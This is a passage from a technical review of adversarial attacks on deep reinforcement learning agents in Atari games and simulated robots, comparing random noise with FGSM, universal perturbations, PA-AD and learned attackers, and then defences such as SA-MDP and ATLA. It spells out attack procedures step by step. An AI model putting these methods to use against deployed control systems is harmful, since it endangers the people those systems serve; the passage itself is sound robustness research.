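SEBA did more damage without the agent's weights than MAD did with them, which shows that attackers can't be ranked simply by how much they know about the agent. An attacker can use the gradient to work out how to change the agent's next action, and the rewards to learn which changes lower the agent's reward. MAD uses only the gradient and SEBA only the rewards. PA-AD uses both, and it did the most damage in all three games.

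PA-AD lost that lead on five simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees camera images. On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot must run as fast as it can, the agent's return fell from 859 to 1.6 under SEBA, 147 under PA-AD and 151 under projected gradient descent. The ranking is less certain than it looks, because Huang, Jin and colleagues had to adapt PA-AD to images and gave it their own generator architecture.

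Their main comparisons don't include plain noise. The nearest substitute is the Square attack, which searches over random changes and used 202 queries to the agent at each step. On Reacher Hard, where a robot arm has to touch a small target, the return was 870.7 under this attack and 870.9 without it. A single random change of the same size, picked without any queries, would presumably have done no more damage. But the same search cut the return on Cheetah Run from 859 to 183, so the Reacher result is weak evidence of how noise would do on other tasks.

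### One pattern for every frame

A universal perturbation is blind to the current frame. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed such patterns for DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their attacker has the weights and prepares the pattern before the game:

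1. Record the inputs the agent receives in one episode, and copy its network.
2. Keep only the inputs where the choice of action seems to matter. For each input, convert the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax and compute their variance. Keep the input if its variance is at least the average over the episode.
3. Start with a blank pattern r, which changes nothing.
4. Take the recorded inputs one at a time. If adding r already changes the agent's action, move on. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that does, add it to r, and cut back any entry that now exceeds ε in size.
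5. After each pass, count the share of inputs on which r changes the action. Stop when it reaches 95 per cent or after a set number of passes.

The extra change in step 4 comes from DeepFool, a method for finding the nearest decision boundary. Let a be the action the agent currently prefers, b the action whose boundary is nearest, and w the gradient of Q(b) − Q(a). If the boundary were flat, the shortest step to it would be

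Δr = |Q(b) − Q(a)| · w / ‖w‖₂².

Real boundaries bend, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

Tekgul and colleagues made two versions. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each of the four frames in the stack. UAP-O uses one 84 by 84 pattern for all four, made by averaging w over the frames. They describe an agent that collects four new frames for every decision, so an attacker always knows which position in the stack a frame will take. In the more common design, successive stacks overlap and each frame moves through all four positions, so only UAP-O could be applied without changing the agent's memory.

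A simpler attack, OSFW(U), averages the FGSM gradients over the first part of the recorded episode and takes the sign of the result. It adapts an earlier method, OSFW, that recomputes the average during each game.

### Damage and speed

Tekgul and colleagues compared these attacks with FGSM and random noise for ε up to 0.01, averaging the returns over ten games. Random noise caused no significant drop for any of the nine agents. FGSM was the most effective attack, and UAP-S came second in almost every case. At ε = 0.004 (about one grey level) and above, UAP-S cut every agent's return by more than half. At ε = 0.01, every attack other than random noise destroyed the agent's performance, except against the PPO agent in Freeway.

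These are the results for the DQN agents at ε = 0.01, with computing times for Pong:

| Attack | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway | Preparation | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | – | – |
| FGSM, recomputed for each stack | −21.0 | 0.0 | none | 1.3 ms |
| UAP-S, four fixed patterns | −21.0 | 2.1 | 36 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O, one fixed pattern | −19.8 | 4.0 | 138 s | 0.027 ms |
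| OSFW(U), one average gradient | −21.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
| OSFW, average taken during play | −20.0 | 2.0 | none | 5.3 s |

In Pong, the attacks that ignored the current frame did almost as much damage as FGSM. In Freeway, they left the agent with at most four crossings out of 34. The noise comparison covers more agents than Kos and Song's, but it gives only a minimum for how much larger noise would have to be. UAP-S halved the return at a bound of 0.004 and noise had no effect at 0.01, so noise would need a bound more than 2.5 times as large to halve the return.

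The game produces a new frame every 16.7 ms (60 frames per second), and the DQN agent takes about 0.4 ms to respond. An attack that takes longer than the remaining 16.3 ms has to pause the game or skip frames. OSFW takes 5.3 seconds, or more than 300 frames, so it has to either pause the game or start late. Adding a ready-made pattern takes about one six-hundredth of the available time.

FGSM is also fast enough, taking 1.3 ms for the DQN agent and 2.1 ms for the others, but it requires access to the agent's memory. It needs the complete stack of frames to compute a perturbation, and by then the agent has already stored the earlier frames, so the attacker has to overwrite them. With a fixed pattern, the attacker can perturb each frame as it arrives. The fixed pattern's speed advantage would matter more on slower hardware or against a larger network, where there might not be time to compute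 a gradient between two frames.

As tested, Tekgul and colleagues' real-time attack required access to the inside of the system, because they added their patterns to the frames after the program had shrunk them and converted them to grey. Unlike the smallest FGSM perturbations, a change of 0.01 would survive rounding to whole grey levels, but a pattern on the screen or camera lens would also have to survive the shrinking.

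Tekgul and colleagues also tried fixed patterns on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, whose PPO agents receive numerical readings instead of images. FGSM was the strongest attack on Humanoid, but on Walker2d the fixed pattern was stronger once ε reached 0.12. All the attacks needed a bound of about 0.2 on changes to the readings to be effective. They attribute this to the loss they used, which lowers the agent's value estimate and so affects its choice of action only indirectly. They also describe agents trained to withstand attacks, some of which resisted the fixed patterns at ε = 0.01.

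### Why a fixed pattern works

A universal perturbation, like random noise, does not depend on the current frame, but the attacker fits it to the network before the game. At least in these games, the damage therefore depends much more on whether the attacker knows the network than on whether the attacker sees the frame.

The formula for transfer also applies to a fixed pattern ε·sign(h) added to every frame. The gradient g differs from frame to frame, and p is now the share of each frame's gradient that the pattern matches in sign. If the gradients' signs were unrelated across frames, p would stay near ½ and the pattern would do no better than noise. If part of the gradient stays the same throughout the game, the pattern can exploit that part on every frame.

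Episodes of an Atari game look much alike, which helps the attacker. Tekgul and colleagues tested this by using OSFW(U), which makes a pattern from average gradients, against a classifier for ImageNet, whose images have little in common. The pattern fooled the classifier on up to 30 per cent of images, compared with 78 per cent for the original universal perturbation method, on which UAP-S is based. OSFW(U) was one of the best attacks in Pong and Freeway, so it seems to work well there largely because the frames are similar.

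Korkmaz gives a linear example in which a fixed pattern can be chosen without any information about the frame. The agent scores each action a by wₐ·s, where s is the input, and plays the action with the highest score. Adding the pattern c·w_b to every frame, where b is one of the actions, raises the score of b by c‖w_b‖₂² and changes the score of any other action a by c·(wₐ·w_b). As long as the weights of the actions don't overlap too much, b gains on each other action, and the gain is the same on every frame. Once c is large enough to close the widest gap, the agent always plays b, so a Pong agent could be made to move only down and lose nearly every point.

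Korkmaz tests whether deep networks behave this way. She computes the direction to the nearest decision boundary on a single frame, then adds a change of fixed length in that direction to every frame of a different episode. She sets the length so that a change of the same length in a random direction has no significant effect on the return. The random direction is a particularly good control for a universal perturbation because it is also the same on every frame, whereas ordinary noise changes from frame to frame.

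The harmful directions correlated strongly from frame to frame, and in several cases they pushed the agent towards the same action on different frames, as in the linear example. In several cases they also harmed agents trained on other games. An attacker could then harm an agent with a pattern computed from a network trained on a different game, although a random pattern of the same length would not harm it.

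### An agent that remembers

Most of the agents above choose each action from a few recent frames. DreamerV3, a newer kind of agent, learns a model of its environment and acts from an internal state that it updates with every frame, so earlier observations can soften the effect of a bad one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, tried a universal perturbation in the style of Tekgul and colleagues on DreamerV3 agents, with a bound of ε = 24/255, or about 0.094. Each attack began at step 200 of the episode:

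| Task | No attack | Fixed pattern | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| Walker Walk (simulated robot) | 952 | 731 | 704 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The Pong agent lost only three points to the fixed pattern, even though the pattern's bound was nine times the one that took Tekgul and colleagues' DQN agent from 21 to −21. DreamerV3's memory may explain this, but so may the way Wang and colleagues made the pattern. They replaced the search for decision boundaries with gradient steps on a loss that measures how far the action probabilities move. If that loss was KL divergence, which they give as an example, its gradient is zero at the blank pattern they started from, because an unchanged frame gives the smallest possible divergence. The first steps would then have had no useful direction. Each result also comes from only five episodes. In the other two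 tasks, the fixed pattern did as much damage as CIVA, or nearly as much.

CIVA lies between using one fixed pattern and computing a fresh perturbation for every frame. The attacker first computes 600 perturbations that lower the agent's value estimate and extracts the 32 directions that account for most of their variation. During play, the attacker looks at each frame but chooses only how to combine those 32 directions, whereas an unrestricted perturbation of a 64 by 64 pixel colour image could vary in 12,288 dimensions.

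Wang and colleagues report no result for plain noise, but they tested an attack that replaced the 32 fitted directions with 32 random ones. The attacker still had full access to the weights and optimised the combination of directions. The return on Walker Walk fell by 6.9 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the fitted directions. Fawzi and colleagues call this kind of perturbation semi-random noise. Under their theorem for nearly flat boundaries, an attacker confined to 32 random directions out of 12,288 needs a perturbation with about 20 times the norm that an unrestricted attacker needs.

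Searching all 12,288 dimensions lowered the return by only 12.6 per cent. This search could have found any change that CIVA could, so its weakness must lie in how it chose changes. It took only a few gradient steps per frame, and those steps were meant to lower the agent's value estimate on that frame, without regard to later ones. The 32 fitted directions summarise what worked across hundreds of frames, which seems to have helped more here than being able to search every dimension on each frame.

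## Noise and attacks compared on thirteen Atari agents and four simulated robots

Most of the attacks described so far consider one frame at a time. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the critical point attack) compared several attacks of this kind with random noise and with two attacks that plan ahead in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). For each agent, they used the same ε for the noise and every attack, and perturbed every frame.

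Their Atari experiments use random-sign noise as a baseline, which is an unusually good choice because it differs from an FGSM perturbation only in direction. They scaled pixels to between 0 and 1 and averaged each return over 1,000 episodes, whereas most of the studies above used ten or fewer.

### Attacks on one frame at a time

Four of the attacks choose each perturbation without considering later frames.

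One is FGSM. In 2020, Korkmaz proposed a refinement that has the same aim but takes ten steps and uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the previous steps. Any advantage over plain FGSM could come from the extra steps, the momentum, or both.

The lowest-value attack is a ten-step version of Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack, which steers the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value. An A2C network has no Q-values, so the attack works only on the DQN agents.

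The maximum-difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is labelled MAD in the comparison with SEBA. It is designed to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, which is only loosely related to harming the agent. For example, making the agent more certain of the action it already prefers changes the probabilities but does no damage.

### Why such attacks can miss the worst case

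Suppose an agent has to choose between two roads. The upper road gives 5 points and ends the episode. The lower road leads to a junction where one turn gives 10 points and the other gives none. The agent takes the lower road and then the 10-point turn if left alone. Now suppose an attacker can switch either decision.

All four attacks switch the agent's first decision from the lower road to the upper road. FGSM, with or without momentum, does this because the agent prefers the lower road. The lowest-value attack does it because the upper road is worth 5 and the lower road 10, and the maximum-difference attack does it because a switch is the largest change available. The agent collects 5 points and the episode ends, so the attacker cannot act again. An attacker who plans ahead leaves the first decision alone and switches the second, so the agent collects nothing.

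The loss in expected return from a wrong action, V(s) − Q(s, a), is 5 at the fork and 10 at the junction. The short-sighted attacker causes the loss of 5 at the fork and so never reaches the junction, where it could cause a loss of 10. Q-values are a poor guide for the attacker here because they are calculated as if the agent will play on undisturbed.

Sun and colleagues prove that each of these aims can miss the worst case. Their proofs use small decision problems of this sort in which the attacker can shift the agent's probabilities by limited amounts. The proofs show that such situations exist, but not that they are common in games.

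### Learning the whole attack

One way to plan ahead is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, did. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. At each step:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change for every number in the agent's input.
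2. The attacker cuts back any change larger than ε.
3. The agent acts on the altered input.
4. The attacker receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed, and learns from it.

The best policy in this new problem is the most damaging attacker that ε allows. The attacker must be able to run the agent many times but does not need access to its weights.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with a goal worth +1 and several traps worth −1. The agent stores its policy in a table instead of a neural network. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell, which is enough to make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the goal. Part of an agent's weakness can therefore lie in the policy itself, even if the agent reads its input perfectly.

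This end-to-end attack is difficult because, against an Atari agent, the attacker has to learn a useful change for all 28,224 inputs from the reward alone.

Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) to avoid this. Its director, a network trained on the reversed reward, learns what the agent should be made to do. Its actor, which is not trained, finds the pixels that will make the agent do it. The actor does this by computing a gradient through the agent's network, so PA-AD is a white-box attack.

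Against a DQN agent, the director names one target action â. The actor then looks for an altered frame x′, within ε of the true frame x, that makes

π(â | x′) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | x′)

as large as possible, where π comes from applying a softmax to the Q-values. The director therefore chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting 28,224 numbers.

An A2C agent draws its action from its probabilities, so the director instead gives a direction d for those probabilities, with one number per action and a total of zero. It might ask for more "up" and less "stay", for example. The actor tries to maximise

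‖π(· | x′) − π(· | x)‖ + λ·cos(π(· | x′) − π(· | x), d).

The first term is larger when the probabilities move further, and the second is larger when they move in the requested direction. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1, and varying it from 0.2 to 5 made little difference in the two games and two robot tasks they checked. For both kinds of agent, the actor takes a single FGSM step.

They justify the split by proving that, whichever direction the attacker pushes the policy, pushing as far as ε allows is never worse than pushing less, so the director only has to search over directions. The proof applies to an ideal director, and a trained one may do worse.

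Planning ahead takes a lot of training. Sun and colleagues trained the DQN agents for 6 million frames and the directors that attacked them for 5 million. For A2C, they trained each for 10 million frames.

### Thirteen Atari agents

The table gives each fall in return as a percentage of the most the agent could lose. The lowest possible return is −21 in Pong, −100 in Boxing (where the score is punches landed minus punches taken) and 0 in the other games. A negative figure means the return rose.

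| Agent | ε | Return without attack | Noise | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | Lowest value | Maximum difference | End-to-end | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 17 | 14 | 2 | 100 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 3 | 63 | 66 | 88 | 22 | 6 | 100 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 56 | 35 | 0 | 74 |
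| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 23 | 64 | 78 | 39 | 46 | 23 | 78 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | −2 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 46 | −4 | 84 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 3 | 87 | 89 | 61 | 43 | 11 | 100 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 0 | 76 | 79 | – | 15 | 1 | 88 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 0 | 80 | 90 | – | 97 | 0 | 100 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 59 | 76 | – | 5 | 0 | 80 |
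| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | −1 | 34 | 42 | – | 8 | −3 | 69 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | −1 | 46 | 48 | – | 24 | −1 | 72 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | −4 | 73 | 84 | – | 7 | −6 | 92 |

Random noise reduced the return of twelve of the thirteen Atari agents by 3 per cent or less. In DQN Pong, each pixel changed by only 0.0002 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the changes to all 28,224 inputs add up to less than turning six pixels from black to white. Noise left the return at 21, while FGSM reduced it to −10 and PA-AD to −21. In DQN RoadRunner, noise reduced the score from 46,278 to 44,725, and PA-AD reduced it to zero.

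The direction of the perturbation mattered much more than planning. In the median case, FGSM did about 60 percentage points more damage than noise, while PA-AD did about 11 points more than the best of the other attacks. This comparison slightly understates PA-AD's advantage, because PA-AD could not do more damage where another attack had already wiped out the agent's whole score. PA-AD also benefits from training as well as planning, since its director has learned from millions of frames which actions hurt the agent.

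Its advantage was largest in Alien, at 32 points for DQN and 27 for A2C. It had almost no advantage against DQN in Seaquest, where it left the agent with 2,304 points, compared with 2,337 for FGSM with momentum.

FGSM did more damage than the lowest-value attack in six of the seven DQN games, even though the lowest-value attack aims for the worst action and takes ten times as many steps. This may be because ε is tiny. The lowest-value attack has to make the worst action rank above every other action, while FGSM only needs any one action to rank above the preferred one. If the perturbation is too weak to change the agent's choice, the agent plays as before. FGSM also did more damage than the maximum-difference attack for twelve of the thirteen agents.

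The end-to-end attack, which has the strongest theoretical guarantee, did little more damage than noise. Sun and colleagues note that it behaves like a random attacker at the start of training, and in these games it apparently had not improved much by the end. Large inputs are one obstacle, but the attack also did worse than PA-AD in mountain car, which has just two inputs. In the same number of training steps, it reduced a DQN agent's return to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199, close to the lowest possible return of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of informative rewards in that task, which gives an attacker starting from scratch little to learn from.

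Kos and Song's four runs showed only that the ratio was at least 20. In Sun and colleagues' tests, FGSM lowered an A2C Pong agent's score by 24 points at ε = 0.0005, half the smallest value that Kos and Song plotted. The two agents are different networks, but if Kos and Song's was equally vulnerable, the lower bound on the ratio would double to 40.

### The exception in Seaquest

Noise reduced the DQN agent's return in Seaquest from 10,650 to 8,177, a loss of 23 per cent. Returns varied by almost 3,000 points between episodes, but an average over 1,000 episodes should have a standard error below 100, so that variation can't explain the gap. Such a large loss is surprising because ε was 0.0005, an eighth of one grey level.

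The Seaquest agent may be fragile in general. Seaquest has 18 actions, several of which are often nearly equal in value, so even very weak noise can change which one the agent ranks highest. Each change should lose the agent little reward if its Q-values are accurate, but they may not be, and small losses add up over a long episode.

Another possibility is that any disturbance would have the same effect. The game console follows fixed rules and a DQN agent always plays its highest-valued action, so without noise the agent may repeat sequences of moves it practiced often in training. A single changed action would lead it into less familiar situations. The loss would then depend very little on the size of the noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to occasionally change the agent's choice between actions with similar values.

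The end-to-end attack left almost exactly the same return as noise, 8,152. If the attack had learned nothing useful, its perturbations were in effect a second kind of noise, and the matching result suggests that the loss is real but doesn't show its cause. The A2C agent in Seaquest lost nothing to noise ten times as large. That fits the second explanation, because an agent that samples its actions at random has no fixed sequence of actions for noise to disrupt. However, the A2C agent also played far worse to begin with. Running the DQN agent on clean frames with one random action early in each episode would help decide between the two explanations.

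Losses of 3 or 4 per cent under noise are weak evidence of harm, because the A2C agent in RoadRunner gained 4 per cent with it, which is also more than chance variation between episodes should produce.

### Why such small changes are enough

Sun and colleagues compared a DQN agent for Pong with a CIFAR-10 image classifier of similar architecture. For each input, they picked a wrong action or label at random and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to try to make the network choose it. With ε = 0.005, they succeeded on 15 per cent of the classifier's images and on all of the agent's frames.

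Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training. Training a classifier tends to widen the gap between the correct label's score and the others, because the loss keeps falling as that gap grows. DQN training only moves each Q-value towards an estimate of future reward. If two actions are worth nearly the same, accurate Q-values will be nearly equal, and a small perturbation can reverse their order. They also point out that the usual DQN network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, is small compared with modern image classifiers, and larger networks may be harder to attack.

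The number of inputs may also explain part of the result. Four Atari frames contain about nine times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which helps an attacker with a fixed ε. The experiment covers only one game and one agent.

Eleven of the thirteen Atari budgets are below half a grey level, so rounding the frames to whole levels would remove both the attacks and the noise. The exceptions are the A2C agents in Seaquest and RoadRunner. But PA-AD also works with changes that survive rounding. Sun and colleagues tested another ordinary A2C agent, on BankHeist, with changes of whole grey levels, which an ordinary image file can store. At one grey level, noise lowered the agent's score from 1,228 to 1,223, while PA-AD lowered it to 436. At three grey levels, noise reduced the score by 13 per cent and PA-AD by 77 per cent.

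### Four robots with 11 to 111 inputs

The robot experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Of the four robots, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. The agents receive numbers such as joint angles and speeds instead of pixels, and they output forces for the joints instead of choosing from a list of actions. All four agents learned with PPO.

The results come from two overlapping studies. Sun and colleagues added PA-AD to the attacks that Zhang and colleagues had tested in 2021, and the noise figures in the two papers are identical, so they count as one measurement. Each return is an average over 50 episodes:

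| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
| ε | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Lowering the value estimate | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Imitating the agent | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Maximum difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
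| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| End-to-end | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

Three of these attacks are new here. One lowers the agent's value estimate. Another trains a copy of the agent on 100 recorded episodes, runs the maximum-difference attack on the copy, and applies the result to the original agent, so it doesn't need the original agent's weights.

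PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so in the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker watches the agent play and trains a separate Q-function. A penalty in training keeps the function's estimates steady when the action changes slightly. The attacker then searches for an altered reading s′ that minimises Q(s, π(s′)), the value in the true state s of the action that the altered reading triggers. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik and colleagues had evaluated the action in the altered state instead, and report that the corrected version works better.

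Noise reduced Hopper's return by 34 per cent, Walker2d's by 33 per cent, HalfCheetah's by 23 per cent and Ant's by 7 per cent. Most of the Atari agents lost much less. The attack that lowers the value estimate did no more damage than noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, presumably because a reading with a low estimated value need not lead to a bad action. Within the variation between episodes, the imitation attack was also no better than noise on Hopper and Walker2d, and the maximum-difference attack was no better on Walker2d.

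The strongest attacks did much more damage than the others. Earlier attacks could make HalfCheetah and Ant stop moving, but the end-to-end attack made them run backwards, which is why their returns are negative. It could learn here what it had failed to learn in the Atari games because it had at most 111 numbers to control. PA-AD beat it on three of the four robots, by a wide margin on Ant.

The attacks were tried many more times than the noise. Zhang and colleagues report, for each agent, the strongest of 30 Robust Sarsa attacks and the strongest of 100 to 200 end-to-end attackers. Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 for PA-AD. Most end-to-end attackers were weak. When Sun and colleagues trained them on Walker2d with 216 settings, only one brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. If Sun and colleagues used the same agent as in the table, a typical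 end-to-end attacker did less damage than noise.

### Does the number of inputs explain the difference?

If the dimension argument is right, noise should come closer to matching an attack when the input has fewer numbers. The results on the four robots roughly fit this. Noise did 35 per cent as much damage as the strongest attack on Hopper, 40 per cent on Walker2d, 21 per cent on HalfCheetah and 5 per cent on Ant. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also tested Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 376 inputs. Noise did not lower its return, while their strongest attack cut it from 5,271 to 884.

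But the robots differ from the Atari agents in other ways. Their ε applies to normalised readings, so 0.075 is usually 7.5 per cent of a reading's standard deviation. There is no way to tell whether that is a larger or smaller disturbance than 0.0005 on a pixel. The robots' actions are also continuous, so noise alters the forces at least slightly at every step. In an Atari game, noise affects what a DQN agent does only when it changes which action has the highest estimated value.

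The kind of noise also differs, but that can't explain why noise did more harm to the robots. Zhang and colleagues used uniform noise on the robots, and random-sign noise with the same ε would probably have done more harm.

The number of inputs doesn't explain the differences among the robots either. Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17, and HalfCheetah lost less to noise even though its ε was three times as large. In the usual version of these tasks, an episode ends if Hopper or Walker2d falls over but continues if HalfCheetah does. One stumble can therefore make Hopper or Walker2d lose all the remaining reward. Ant has the most inputs, but it also stands on four legs, so either could explain its small loss.

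The noise figures are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper reports a Hopper agent with the same return without attack, 3,168, and the same ε, but its return under noise was 2,915, a loss of 8 per cent instead of 34. Variation over 50 episodes is too small to explain the difference. Robust Sarsa reduced the agent's return to nearly the same value in both papers, 779 and 794, so the papers probably tested the same agent with different noise. A second Walker2d agent, trained separately, lost only 3 per cent to noise in the 2020 paper. With these figures, the smaller robots' results look much more like those of the Atari agents.

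### Why the results don't rank the games

Sun and colleagues chose ε separately for each agent in the Atari table, and the largest value is 25 times the smallest. A game can therefore look more or less fragile simply because they tested it with a larger or smaller perturbation. For DQN, Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham look the most fragile and Boxing the least, but this is not a reliable ranking of the games.

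How severe an attack appears also depends on how damage is measured. PA-AD lowered the Boxing agent's return from 96 to 19. This 77-point drop is 39 per cent of the most the agent could have lost, since a Boxing score can fall to −100, but 80 per cent of its original return. The robots have no obvious lowest score, since a robot that runs backwards faster gets a lower return. Each row also describes a single trained network. The 1,000 episodes reduce the uncertainty about that network, but they don't show how well another would do if trained on the same game from different starting weights.

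The A2C and DQN agents can still be compared on the five games that appear in both halves of the Atari table. The A2C agent faced the larger ε in all five, but in four it lost a smaller share of its return to PA-AD than the DQN agent did. The exception is Seaquest, where the A2C agent's ε was ten times as large as the DQN agent's. The overall pattern agrees with Huang and colleagues' results for DQN, but it is again unclear whether the cause is how the agents learned or how they choose their actions.

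A proper ranking would require testing several networks for each game and algorithm over the same range of ε. One could then compare the smallest ε at which an attack halves the return with the smallest ε at which noise does. Sun and colleagues varied ε for three DQN and three A2C agents, and PA-AD remained the strongest attack throughout.

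## Agents trained to withstand noise or attacks

The agents compared so far mostly learned on clean inputs, so they might be vulnerable to attack simply because they weren't trained on perturbed ones. Random noise is of limited use for training agents to withstand attacks and for testing their safety, although it is convenient for both because it needs no gradient and no attacker.

### Retraining on noise and on FGSM

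Kos and Song continued training their A3C Pong agent, which had learned on clean frames, while perturbing every frame. They tried random noise at β = 0.05 and 0.1, and FGSM at ε = 0.001 and 0.005. Once an agent played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

Retraining with either random noise or FGSM perturbations could protect the agent if the disturbance in training was strong enough. Agents retrained on FGSM also withstood FGSM perturbations much larger or smaller than those they had trained on. Kos and Song call these results preliminary and say only that FGSM "may be more effective" than noise for retraining.

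A linear score shows how much protection noise training can promise. Suppose that the preferred action keeps its lead on 99 per cent of noisy copies of a frame. If w is the gradient of the lead and σ the standard deviation of the speckle, the lead must be at least 2.33σ‖w‖₂. FGSM can reduce it by at most ε√d‖w‖₂, where d is the number of inputs, so the agent is safe whenever

ε < 2.33σ/√d.

Uniform noise between 0 and β has σ = β/√12, and Kos and Song's frames have √d = 42. Training at β = 0.1 should therefore protect an agent up to at least ε = 0.0016, which covers only the weakest of their three test attacks. To cover ε = 0.01, β would have to be about 0.62, and noise that strong would hide much of the game. An agent may do better than this minimum, but noise training takes a lot of noise to protect against even a small computed perturbation.

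Kos and Song also warn that retrained agents may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks that search for a perturbation by optimisation, though they add that such attacks are often too slow to run during a game. This slowness offers less protection against universal perturbations, which the attacker computes beforehand. The retrained agents' action maps are also fragmented, so FGSM's perturbations may have landed in harmless regions close to harmful ones that an attacker could search for.

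### Penalising changes within the ε-ball

Training on FGSM examples checks one perturbed frame at a time. Zhang and colleagues' SA-MDP method (short for state-adversarial Markov decision process) aims at every frame the attacker could show. For a DQN agent, it adds a penalty to the usual training loss, which *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* writes out as

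R = max{ max over s′ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*)], −c }.

Here a* is the action the agent chooses on the clean frame s, B(s) is the ε-ball, the set of frames within ε of s, and c is a margin. If another action scores 0.2 higher than a* on some frame in the ball, the penalty is 0.2 and training reduces it. Once a* leads by at least c on every frame in the ball, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect. The PPO version, SA-PPO, instead penalises the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities.

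The ball contains too many frames to check individually, so the inner maximum has to be approximated or bounded. RADIAL, a related method, passes the lowest and highest permitted values of each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to get lower and upper bounds on each Q-value. It then penalises overlap between the resulting ranges for different actions, with more weight on pairs whose Q-values are far apart.

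Tekgul and colleagues downloaded SA-MDP agents and attacked them with FGSM and four attacks based on patterns that don't depend on the current frame. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the agent still scored 21 under all five attacks at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.02, which is about two and a half grey levels higher, its score fell to −14.6 under FGSM and to between −20.5 and −21 under the others.

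The defence worked better in Freeway. The SA-MDP agent made 30 crossings without interference, four fewer than the ordinary agent, and still made at least 29 at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.05 it made about 21 under each of the five attacks, while the ordinary agent made two or fewer. The similar results across attacks suggest that the agent used the same simple behaviour each time, perhaps walking forward whatever it saw.

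Testing a defence against only one attack can also be misleading. Tekgul and colleagues tried Visual Foresight, which predicts the current frame from the previous three and acts on the prediction if the real frame looks suspicious. In Pong, it restored the full 21 points under FGSM at every ε they tried. But at ε = 0.01, the return was only 0.7 under their four-pattern attack and −21 under the average-gradient pattern. A fixed pattern is also present in the earlier frames, so it may carry over into the prediction.

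### Training against a learned attacker

ATLA, from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, makes the attacker part of training. It alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the agent and train an end-to-end attacker.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the inputs the attacker alters.

Each phase gives the other side a harder opponent. Sun and colleagues built PA-ATLA by using their own PA-AD as the attacker instead. They then tested three kinds of defended PPO agent on the simulated robots, using the same ε as for the ordinary agents:

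| Robot | Training | No attack | Random noise | End-to-end attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,325 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,129 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
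| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 6,215 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

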